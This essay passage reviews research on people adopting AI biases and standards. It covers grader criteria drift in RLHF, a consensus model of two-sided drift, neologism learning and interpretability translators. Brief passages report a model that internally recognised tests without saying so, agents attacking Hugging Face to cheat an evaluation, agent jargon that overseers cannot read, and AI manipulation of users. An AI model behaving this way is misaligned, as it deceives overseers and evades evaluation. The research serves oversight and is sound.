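The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when the algorithm was always correct. Their estimates rose by about 2 points when they saw a different algorithm's estimates, which were about 25 points too high. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

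A third experiment comes closer to testing a category. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. The share barely changed in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot estimate from demographic data that white men were not the best answer, but they concede that there is no definitive truth, so this experiment has a weaker independent standard of correctness than the other two.

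The face experiment doesn't show whether people began to see faces as sadder or only learned to guess "sad" when unsure, because that was the network's usual answer. The network also kept giving its answers throughout the test.

### Errors that remain without the AI

Someone who defers to a machine repeats its errors because she uses its answers. If she loses access to the machine, she has to rely on her own judgement, and those errors should disappear. If she still makes them, including on cases for which the machine gave no answer, her own way of judging has probably changed.

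Many experiments can't distinguish picking up an AI's views from deferring to them. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that people choosing traits to describe men and women followed a biased AI, whether it reinforced or challenged stereotypes. But the study compared choices made with the AI's help to earlier choices made without it, so participants may only have been deferring to the AI.

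Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens after an AI stops helping people with a task. Participants looked at images of made-up tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark or light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. In one version of the task, a sample was diseased if more than half of its cells were dark. The supposed AI was right about most samples, but it always called samples with 40% dark cells diseased. It correctly called samples with 30% dark cells healthy, so its cut-off was between 30% and 40% instead of 50%.

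In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misjudged 35% of the samples with 40% dark cells. After the AI's help ended, they still misjudged 18%, compared with about 5% for people who had never had it. The share of the AI's effect that persisted is:

persistence = (extra errors after the AI's help ends) / (extra errors with the AI's help)

Here "extra" means above the error rate of people without the AI. In this experiment persistence was 13/29, or about 45%, so more than half of the effect was deference. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33%, and persistence was nearly 90%.

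Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have been slow to resume checking the samples carefully, or may have learned a new criterion from the AI. The errors favour the second explanation. Samples with 60% dark cells are just as close to the correct cut-off as those with 40%, so careless people should have misjudged both. Yet the people who had used the AI misjudged only 1–2% of the 60% samples.

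The researchers also added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. Someone who had adopted its lower cut-off should call these diseased. In the first experiment, people who had already worked with the AI gave the answer that fitted its bias 58% of the time, compared with 43% for people who had not yet worked with it. In the second, the figures were 74% and 53%. This is fairly good evidence that some people's cut-offs moved, though error rates varied so much between participants that many probably kept the correct one.

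These participants had learned the correct rule only minutes earlier, so experienced doctors might hold on to theirs more firmly. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions also changed after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions, apparently because the clinicians had intuitively worked out its criteria.

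Persistence doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In the network experiment, people also kept using the machines' strategy after the machines were gone, and it earned them more points. In the tissue task, the rule about dark cells showed that the new cut-off was worse.

### Writing assistants with a slant

Opinions usually lack a rule like this, so experiments on them can show that people moved toward the position an AI system presented, but not that the position was wrong. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side.

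People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction, and each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

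Accepting suggestions to save time explains only part of the assistant's effect on participants' posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant affected even the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing.

The researchers did not record participants' opinions beforehand because they worried that doing so would make people feel committed to them. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. Those recollections had also shifted, by about 14% of a standard deviation, so they were not a reliable baseline.

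*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In one, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with an AI assistant moved toward the assistant's position, while those of people without one did not shift.

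The other experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggested words shifted. People who read the same arguments as a list shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the change.

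*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed the ones the AI suggested. Someone might reject every sentence the AI suggested about exam fairness and still write an essay on that topic.

Williams-Ceci says her team's experiments can't identify how the assistant changes people's opinions. People may change their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. The last effect would presumably fade as people forgot the arguments.

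None of these studies shows that people adopted a new standard of judgement. A person might support standardized tests more strongly because she now cares more about comparing pupils fairly, or because she has just written three sentences in favour of the tests. If her standard had changed, her opinion of related proposals, such as replacing teachers' grades with a national exam, should change too.

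### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Most participants in the social media study did not notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced. In the newer study, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but this did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

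Warnings had mixed results in the tissue task. Some of the 243 participants in one of Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often each group misjudged the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Group | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
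| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference while participants had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it helped afterwards, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning worked. An earlier experiment in the same series is better evidence, because warned participants made significantly fewer errors overall than unwarned ones.

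People can know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers are wrong. In the 2026 experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. A suspicious person in the tissue task can look at the cells again, but someone writing about the death penalty has no equivalent check, which may be why warnings failed there.

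### How long the effects last

One objection to these findings is that the effects are small or fade quickly. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the biases they found last, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Most studies with longer follow-ups have involved chatbots that argue openly for a position.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only about 14% remained when researchers contacted participants again. In its experiment on charitable giving, there was no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

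By contrast, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that the chatbot's effect had not faded after two weeks. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Ratings that started above five averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Those that started below five averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7.

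This design has a weakness, because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate something again and unusually low ones tend to rise, and the chatbot pushed ratings in those same directions. The control condition would hardly have shown this effect, because its acts started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out, but a better control would have been acts with equally extreme ratings that the chatbot did not discuss. Participants also rated the same acts each time, and their views on punishment did not change consistently, so "moral values" is too strong a description of what changed.

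The longest direct test of hidden influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of an everyday chatbot. One version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36.

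The hidden version had little effect partly because 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If it had no effect on them, the average effect on the others was still only about 0.06. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards. If only 14% of that effect lasted, as in the study of expert persuaders, it would fall to about 0.05.

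In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Even when the AI's influence lasts, it may affect only the question people discussed.

| Study | Latest measurement | Did people judge new cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | While the AI was still in use | Yes |
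| Vicente and Matute, tissue samples | Minutes after the AI's help ended | Yes |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | Shortly after writing | No |
| Teng and colleagues, moral ratings | Two weeks later | No |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Three weeks later | No |

The other studies either tested people on new cases almost immediately or waited weeks and asked about the same subjects again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested people on new cases over four weeks. Its 67 participants discussed news items with a chatbot and then judged new items alone. The conversations made them less likely to believe the false items they had discussed, but did not lastingly improve their ability to spot other false items. They had apparently accepted the chatbot's verdicts without learning to judge items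 themselves.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for political opinions, especially on subjects that rarely come up, but weaker for tools that people use on every case. Users of the hidden persuader averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, whereas participants in the tissue task saw the AI make the same error ten times in one session. A doctor with a similarly biased tool could see its error every working day.

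## Graders whose standards shift toward the system they grade

Companies use graders' ratings to train and test AI systems. A grader may read thousands of answers from one language model, and if her standard shifts toward those answers, the next round of training will push the model toward a standard that its own earlier answers influenced. A doctor who picks up a biased tool's errors, by contrast, doesn't usually retrain the tool.

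### What ratings are supposed to measure

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, graders often read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The model that learns to predict their judgements, called a reward model, gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick:

chance that a grader prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

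This is the Elo formula from chess on a different scale, with answers in place of players. If the two answers' scores are equal, the predicted chance that a grader prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the graders' choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. They also use ratings to test models, for example by asking graders to compare a new model's answers with an old one's.

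Both uses assume that the graders' standard doesn't depend on the model. If that standard shifted while they were grading, higher ratings may only mean that the graders have come to like what the model was already doing.

### Criteria that form during grading

People may not have a complete standard before they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers grade the work of a language model, GPT-3.5, which had tried to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The developers marked its outputs good or bad and listed their criteria. A stronger model, GPT-4, turned the criteria into automatic checks, and the software kept the checks that best matched the developers' marks.

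The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Sometimes people added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and sometimes they reinterpreted one they already had. Two developers at first rejected any output in which an entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

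The developers may have learned that the rule had always been too strict for tweets, or they may have given in because GPT-3.5 kept breaking it. They could have checked by grading another system's answers to the same tweets. If they had relaxed the rule only after reading answers that broke it, the model's behaviour would be the likelier cause.

One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades that reflected a standard they no longer held. Another developer, unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

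Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which errors students make. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a teacher can usually use a textbook to check which answers are wrong.

GPT-4 also suggested criteria to all nine developers, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. The suggestions may have matched what they already wanted, or people may take a sensible criterion for their own after reading it. Six of the nine asked for suggestions before they had written a criterion or graded anything in the software, so they had no earlier record of their standards to compare with the suggestions. Developers did keep some control, typically deleting some suggestions and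 adding one or two criteria of their own.

Some graders also see a model's written critique of the answer they are judging. A critique can improve a grade without changing the grader's standard, by pointing out a mistake she can verify. But it could also change what she cares about. In the tissue experiment, people's cut-offs stayed partly shifted toward a biased AI's after its help ended, and slanted writing assistants shifted the opinions even of people who accepted none of the suggested text. Those participants weren't grading AI systems, so the comparison is indirect. A direct test would give some graders deliberately slanted critiques, then ask all the graders to grade new answers without critiques.

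### A model of two-sided drift

A simple model shows where this could lead if both sides keep moving. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of how quickly real graders change. Take the rudeness example again, with the person's boundary, h, starting at 40 and the machine's, m, at 70. In each round, the person moves a fraction a of the way toward the machine, and retraining moves the machine a fraction b of the way toward the person:

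new h = h + a × (m − h)

new m = m − b × (m − h)

Let a be 0.2 and b be 0.1. In the first round the gap is 30, so the person moves up 6 points to 46 and the machine moves down 3 points to 67. The gap is now 21, and it keeps shrinking by 30% a round.

To find where they meet, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The terms containing the gap cancel, which means that b × h + a × m never changes. When both boundaries reach the same point, that total equals (a + b) times the point, so:

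meeting point = (b × h + a × m) / (a + b)

Using the starting values, this is (0.1 × 40 + 0.2 × 70) / 0.3, or 60, so the person has closed two thirds of the gap.

This is a two-member version of a model of consensus that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In his model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everybody's. Members who give others little weight, as the machine does here, have more influence on the final opinion, which need not be correct.

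If a is zero, as ordinary training from ratings assumes, the person stays at 40 and the machine eventually reaches 40 too. If b is zero instead, because nobody retrains the machine, the person ends up at 70.

Suppose the messages are spread evenly over the scores from 0 to 100. The person and the machine disagree only about messages that score between their boundaries, so the percentage they agree on is 100 minus the gap.

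| Round | Person's boundary | Machine's boundary | Agreement with each other | Machine's agreement with the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 46 | 67 | 79% | 73% |
| 2 | 50.2 | 64.9 | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 56.6 | 61.7 | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| 10 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 99.2% | 79.7% |
| Eventually | 60 | 60 | 100% | 80% |

Measured agreement rises by 30 points, but only 10 of those points come from the machine moving toward the person's original view. A company that looked only at the fourth column would conclude that training had worked perfectly.

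### How oversight becomes circular

The person may still have been right to move her boundary. If the correct boundary is 40, her accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, while the machine's rose from 70% to 80%. If the correct boundary is 60, her accuracy rose from 80% to 100%, and the machine's rose from 90% to 100%. The ratings would be identical either way, so the agreement figure doesn't show whether she drifted or learned.

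The agreement also can't show whether the machine's standard was sensible to begin with. If the machine had started at 100 and called almost nothing rude, people and the machine would have met at 80 and again agreed perfectly. Oversight by ratings can become circular in this way, because people would approve of the machine for meeting a standard that came largely from the machine.

This circularity affects only some of the graders' judgments. In the original example, the graders and the machine agreed from the start about messages scoring below 40 or above 70, and they continue to agree. If a later version began to call friendly messages rude, the graders would still object. Their approval stops being independent evidence for the messages they and the machine once disagreed about, which is where oversight has the most to correct.

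An outside check changes the result. Suppose that the person also learns, now and then, how recipients took the messages, and that this pulls her a fraction c of the way toward the correct boundary, t:

new h = h + a × (m − h) + c × (t − h)

The machine's boundary stops moving only when m equals h. The middle term is then zero, so the person's boundary stops moving only when h equals t. As long as retraining continues and c is greater than zero, however small, both can come to rest only at the correct boundary.

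Getting there can take a long time. If t is 40 and c is 0.01, the person's boundary climbs to about 59, then takes around 210 rounds to fall back to 50, which is more than 17 years at one round a month. If the check pulls as strongly as the machine does, with c at 0.2, her boundary peaks at about 51 and is back to 45 by round 24. A weak check therefore determines where the process ends, but may have little effect on the next few versions of the machine.

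The pull must also be toward the correct standard, and t will have drifted too if the recipients have been using the same machine. A grader's loyalty to her original standard can't replace this pull. If she keeps being drawn back to where she started, the equation is identical with t fixed at 40, and she and the machine would end up at 40 even if 60 were correct.

### The case for learning the machine's concepts

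In the drift model, a shift in a grader's standards toward the machine's looks like contamination. Hewitt and colleagues come close to the opposite view, arguing that people need new words for machine concepts because familiar words encourage them to assume that a machine groups things as they do. People who can't refer to a machine's concept will also find it hard to ask for it, avoid it or combine it with others.

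They want these words to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to reuse, as "doomscroll" is. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful. They also think a concept has to be within reach of what its learners already understand, which is why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions.

One objection is that people don't need new words, since they can describe a new idea with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one mentioned it. Without the word, people also couldn't form others from it, such as "houseboat". This is a good argument for naming concepts that people use often, but it doesn't show that people can't understand AI without new words, as the paper's title claims.

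The proposal helps graders most by keeping two standards separate. Hewitt and colleagues use one word for answers that are good by people's standard and another for answers that are good by the model's. If the standards differ only on length, a user can ask for an answer that is good by the model's standard but short. The person in the rudeness example could keep "rude" for messages above 40 and learn "machine-rude" for those above 70. The drift model can't represent this because it allows each person only one boundary.

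### Training and testing a new word

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. To add a new word, the researchers copy the list of an existing word that has little to do with the concept. They put the new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one answer that fits the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new word's numbers to make the fitting answer more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

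In one test, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for variety and asked Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favours 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

They also trained a word for answers that Gemma rates as good, using answers it had scored high or low. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, but refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good". Refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so a reader can learn something about Gemma's standard from this response without sharing it. The effect on the scores was modest, an average of 3.8 out of 5 against 3.2.

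A later paper by the same three researchers and a colleague, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven new words more thoroughly. It measured how far each one moved the model from its ordinary behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples:

gap closed = (result with the word − ordinary result) / (result in the examples − ordinary result)

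Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for one of the words averaged 1.2. That word closed 98% of the gap, so Gemma's answers with it averaged about two sentences. The average across all seven words was 92%, though a word for long answers closed only 36% of its gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check each explanation, they substituted it for the word and measured the gap again. Longer descriptions, which another model had summarised from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap on average. So ordinary language could often replace the new word, which supports the view that existing words are enough.

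Single-word synonyms did much worse, closing 39% of the gap even when the researchers counted only the best one for each concept. Some synonyms seem to reflect where the training began. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, training had started from the numbers for "single", and Gemma offered "solitary" and "lone" as synonyms. Those closed 2% and 1% of the gap in the replacement test, which showed that they were poor explanations.

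The strangest synonym Gemma offered for the word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack", and it worked. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to make answers shorter, and the researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

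These tests measure how a model responds to a word, not whether people understand the concept. Someone could use "lack" effectively without knowing why it works. In one experiment, researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability, a quality people would struggle to describe. The word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they showed Gemma examples instead. A person who asks for such answers can direct Gemma, but only toward those that Gemini rates as more probable. To show that people had learned the concept, researchers would have to ask them to sort new answers themselves, as the pathologists did with patches of tumour tissue.

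### Translating a model into ordinary language

Researchers can try to translate a model's internal activity into words people already know, instead of teaching people new words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to read. They train one copy to turn a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the numbers.

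Anthropic used this method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but didn't mention this in its answers, so someone grading only the answers would have missed it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's researchers now care more about such tools. As models improve, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. One recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's monitors already use translations of internal activity, but the team doesn't consider these translations reliable enough to be the main defence.

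Translating a model's concepts into familiar words requires people to learn less than a new vocabulary does, and if it works, it doesn't change their standards. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, one copy of the model could write "lack" to mean "brief", and the other could decode it correctly while a human reader misunderstood. A fluent description in familiar words can also hide a difference between the model's concept and the reader's, which is the problem that worries Hewitt and colleagues.

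A related tool translates a model's intermediate concepts into single words or pieces of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding clusters of noisy data and filtering out spurious words. Its output is easy to read, but when no existing word fits a concept, the tool can at best give one that is close in meaning.

Plausible descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a translator works, especially if the people judging them have read many of its earlier descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a better test on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so the right diagnosis was known in advance. AI agents that could use the translations were better at finding out what was wrong than agents without them. This test checks the translator independently, at least for the kinds of flaw that researchers think to plant.

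A third approach lets the person correct the machine's interpretation before it acts. In *Alignment Games*, a system asked to make a poster appealing to a young child might show that its interpretation covered colour, lettering and pictures. The person could then reply that it had left out the amount of text. In the drift model, this should make b larger, because the machine gets more precise corrections. It could also make a larger if people start from the machine's list and forget what they would have listed themselves. The framework doesn't assume that the interpretation a system displays matches what is happening inside it.

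### Jargon that agents invent

People may have to learn some machine vocabulary whether or not researchers design it for them. In September 2026, the company Emergence reported on eight simulated worlds in which small groups of AI agents had interacted for days or weeks. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, according to Baronchelli (2026) in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Yet agents in one world began calling outside reviewers "cold hands", and those in another said "the ledger remembers" to warn that an agent's record would be held against it. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *"Мова", якої люди не розуміють* (2026) that agents used the second phrase almost 5,000 times.

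Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that up to half of the agents' messages became unintelligible to people. The headline goes too far. Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups form conventions, points out that no one has shown that the agents invented a whole language or deliberately hid anything. Emergence also ran each world only once, so nobody knows how often such jargon would appear.

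The linguist Tony Thorne used ChatGPT to help interpret five of the agents' sentences and published its translations in *Language and Innovation* (Thorne 2026). One agent had described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". ChatGPT translated this as three people reviewing a document and making it more accurate, which is close to how the agents used the phrase. But it marked the meaning of "Article 5" in another sentence as unclear. People who rely on one language model to explain what other models write need some way to notice wrong explanations, such as checking them against what the agents did next.

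Baronchelli also describes a case where the vocabulary mattered more. During evaluations at OpenAI, agents found a shared message board and developed rules for coordinating their work. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" began to have practical effects. The agents' projects included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which they hoped would help them cheat an evaluation. The research organisations METR and Redwood later investigated it. Baronchelli says the conventions didn't cause the attack but helped the agents carry it out.

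Hewitt and colleagues are right that anyone overseeing such agents has to learn their words. But overseers need to understand the agents' categories without adopting their standards. They have to know what the agents treat as a valid veto and still be able to judge that the whole project should never have started.

### Keeping graders independent

Shankar and colleagues suggest asking people to regrade earlier outputs after changing their criteria, and settling disputed grades by majority vote or outside assessment. Regrading makes the grades consistent, but it applies the newest standard to every output and can overwrite the evidence that the standard changed, so developers should keep the old grades. Majority votes remove individual mistakes, but they don't correct a shift that all the graders share.

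The easiest remedy is to record the graders' original standard. Before graders see a new model, they could judge a fixed set of answers and give their reasons, then judge the same answers again some months later. In the drift model, a grader who had moved from 40 to 60 would change her verdict on a fifth of the set. She might remember some of her earlier verdicts, so dividing similar answers between the two sessions would be better. A comparison group that grades something else would show how much people drift without seeing the model.

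Criteria drift limits what such a record can contain: if people discover some of their criteria only by reading outputs, they can't write them all down beforehand. Having graders read answers from many sources, including people and older models, would draw out more of these criteria without tying them to one system. If developers always correct graders to match the record, they will also preserve its errors.

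Another option is to keep bringing in graders who haven't worked with the machine. In the drift model, if a new person with a boundary of 40 grades each round, the machine's boundary falls to about 50 after ten rounds, instead of 60 when the same person grades every round. But measured agreement is only about 90% with new graders, compared with 99% with the same grader. A company that chose the procedure with higher agreement would therefore choose the one that had shifted its grader's boundary.

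New graders cost money to recruit and train, and they may miss mistakes that an experienced grader would catch. Their standards can also shift quickly, as in the tissue experiment, where participants picked up a biased cut-off in a single session. And people who have never graded a model may still have absorbed its standards by using it at home or reading what it wrote for others.

Of these remedies, only delayed outcomes can show which standard is better. Developers can check whether code still worked a month later, a forecast came true or a patient recovered. By then they may have replaced the model, and many other things will have affected the result. Outcomes also cover only part of what makes an answer good. They can show that medical advice worked, but not whether it was kind, and a company that trains only on outcomes may neglect whatever it doesn't measure. For simple properties such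 as word count, a fixed computer check gives an immediate answer, and several of Shankar's developers trusted such checks more than their own grades.

Finally, graders could work with several unrelated models. If one model's boundary is at 70 and another's is at 10, equal pulls toward each will cancel out for a person at 40. Developers could also assign graders to different models at random, then have everyone grade the same new answers. If each group then preferred answers in its own model's style, exposure must have shifted the graders' standards. This test needs no record of the original standard, but it needs twice as many graders and models that differ from each other. Language models' judgments tend to match one another more than they match human readers', so the models may pull both groups in the same direction, and the test would miss the shift.

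## How to tell learning from manipulation

If researchers show that a grader's standard moved toward a model's, they still have to decide whether she learned something or the model manipulated her. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Philosophers disagree about how to make this definition precise, and the disagreement matters most when no outside check can show whether the new standard is better.

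Taste in music has no such check. Suppose a listener thinks good music develops slowly and rewards close attention. Her music service gradually gives her more short songs with catchy openings, mostly late in the evening, when she is too tired to skip them. A year later, her standard for judging music has changed along with her playlist. She now thinks a good song should catch her attention within ten seconds, and the long pieces she used to love seem badly made.

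### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Suppose a listener knows that a music service's software picks her songs, but can't see that it saves the short ones for when she is tired. By this definition, the service is manipulating her.

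Influence that people notice is a problem for the account. Suppose the service instead shows her a message whenever she plays a long piece: "Your friends have all moved on from this." She knows what it is doing, and gives in because she dislikes feeling left out. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises this problem using the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but still seem manipulative. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the intention to get one.

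Hidden influence can also be harmless. If the service secretly arranged symphonies from easy to difficult, the listener might learn to follow them, and most people would call that good teaching. Susser and colleagues can answer that this doesn't exploit a weakness. That seems right, but it makes exploitation at least as important as secrecy, and we still need to define what counts as exploiting a weakness.

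### Reason, trickery and pressure

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message changes people's behavior without any thought on their part. By this definition, the service wouldn't be manipulating the listener, who hears every song and decides what to play. Almost no one else would count as a manipulator either, since even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about.

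Taken loosely, the account covers any influence that isn't a rational argument, including acceptable ones. A friend who plays the listener a record, for example, offers no argument. Noggle's article adds the examples of dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Several philosophers therefore propose that manipulation makes people respond worse to the reasons they have. This fits a service that waits until the listener is tired, but it is hard to apply to taste, because it requires saying what counts as a good reason for liking a song.

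On one account, manipulation is a form of trickery that leads people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or misplaced attention. A service that falsely told the listener that trained musicians prefer short songs would be manipulating her. This account fails to cover the openly nagging service, which tricks nobody. The account also requires a way to tell which states of mind are faulty. Anyone can check a claim about musicians, but calling her new taste faulty assumes that her old one was better.

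Manipulation could instead be defined as pressure that falls short of coercion. This definition covers the nagging but not the false claim about musicians, which puts no pressure on her. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers both cases. But as Noggle points out, this view doesn't explain why two such different things belong together. It therefore offers little guidance for an unfamiliar case, such as choosing songs for when someone is tired.

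### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, but doesn't settle on one definition. Each feature is inadequate as a definition on its own.

| Feature | What it would mean for the music service | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: training rewards the influence | It earns more reward once she likes short songs | A tutoring program rewarded for pupils' correct answers also gains by changing them |
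| Intent: the system acts as if planning how the influence will serve its objective | It picks songs for their effect on her taste | A chatbot copies guilt trips from its training text without any plan |
| Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She can't see why short songs arrive late at night | The nagging is open |
| Harm: she would have been better off without it | She loses music that she valued | The service tricks her into lowering the volume, which protects her hearing |

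Developers can look for an incentive to change the listener's taste by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If a path runs from the service's choices through her taste to its reward, the service could gain by changing her taste, as simulated recommenders did, though it might still never learn to do so.

Testing for intent is harder. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. Developers could also retrain the music service on simulated listeners whose taste never changes. If it stopped favouring short songs, it had presumably been choosing them for their effect on taste. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes.

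*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the European Union's proposed ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. It treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a requirement, because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that courts could infer an AI's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. The test of foreseeable effects would cover the chatbot that copies guilt trips, although foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intent.

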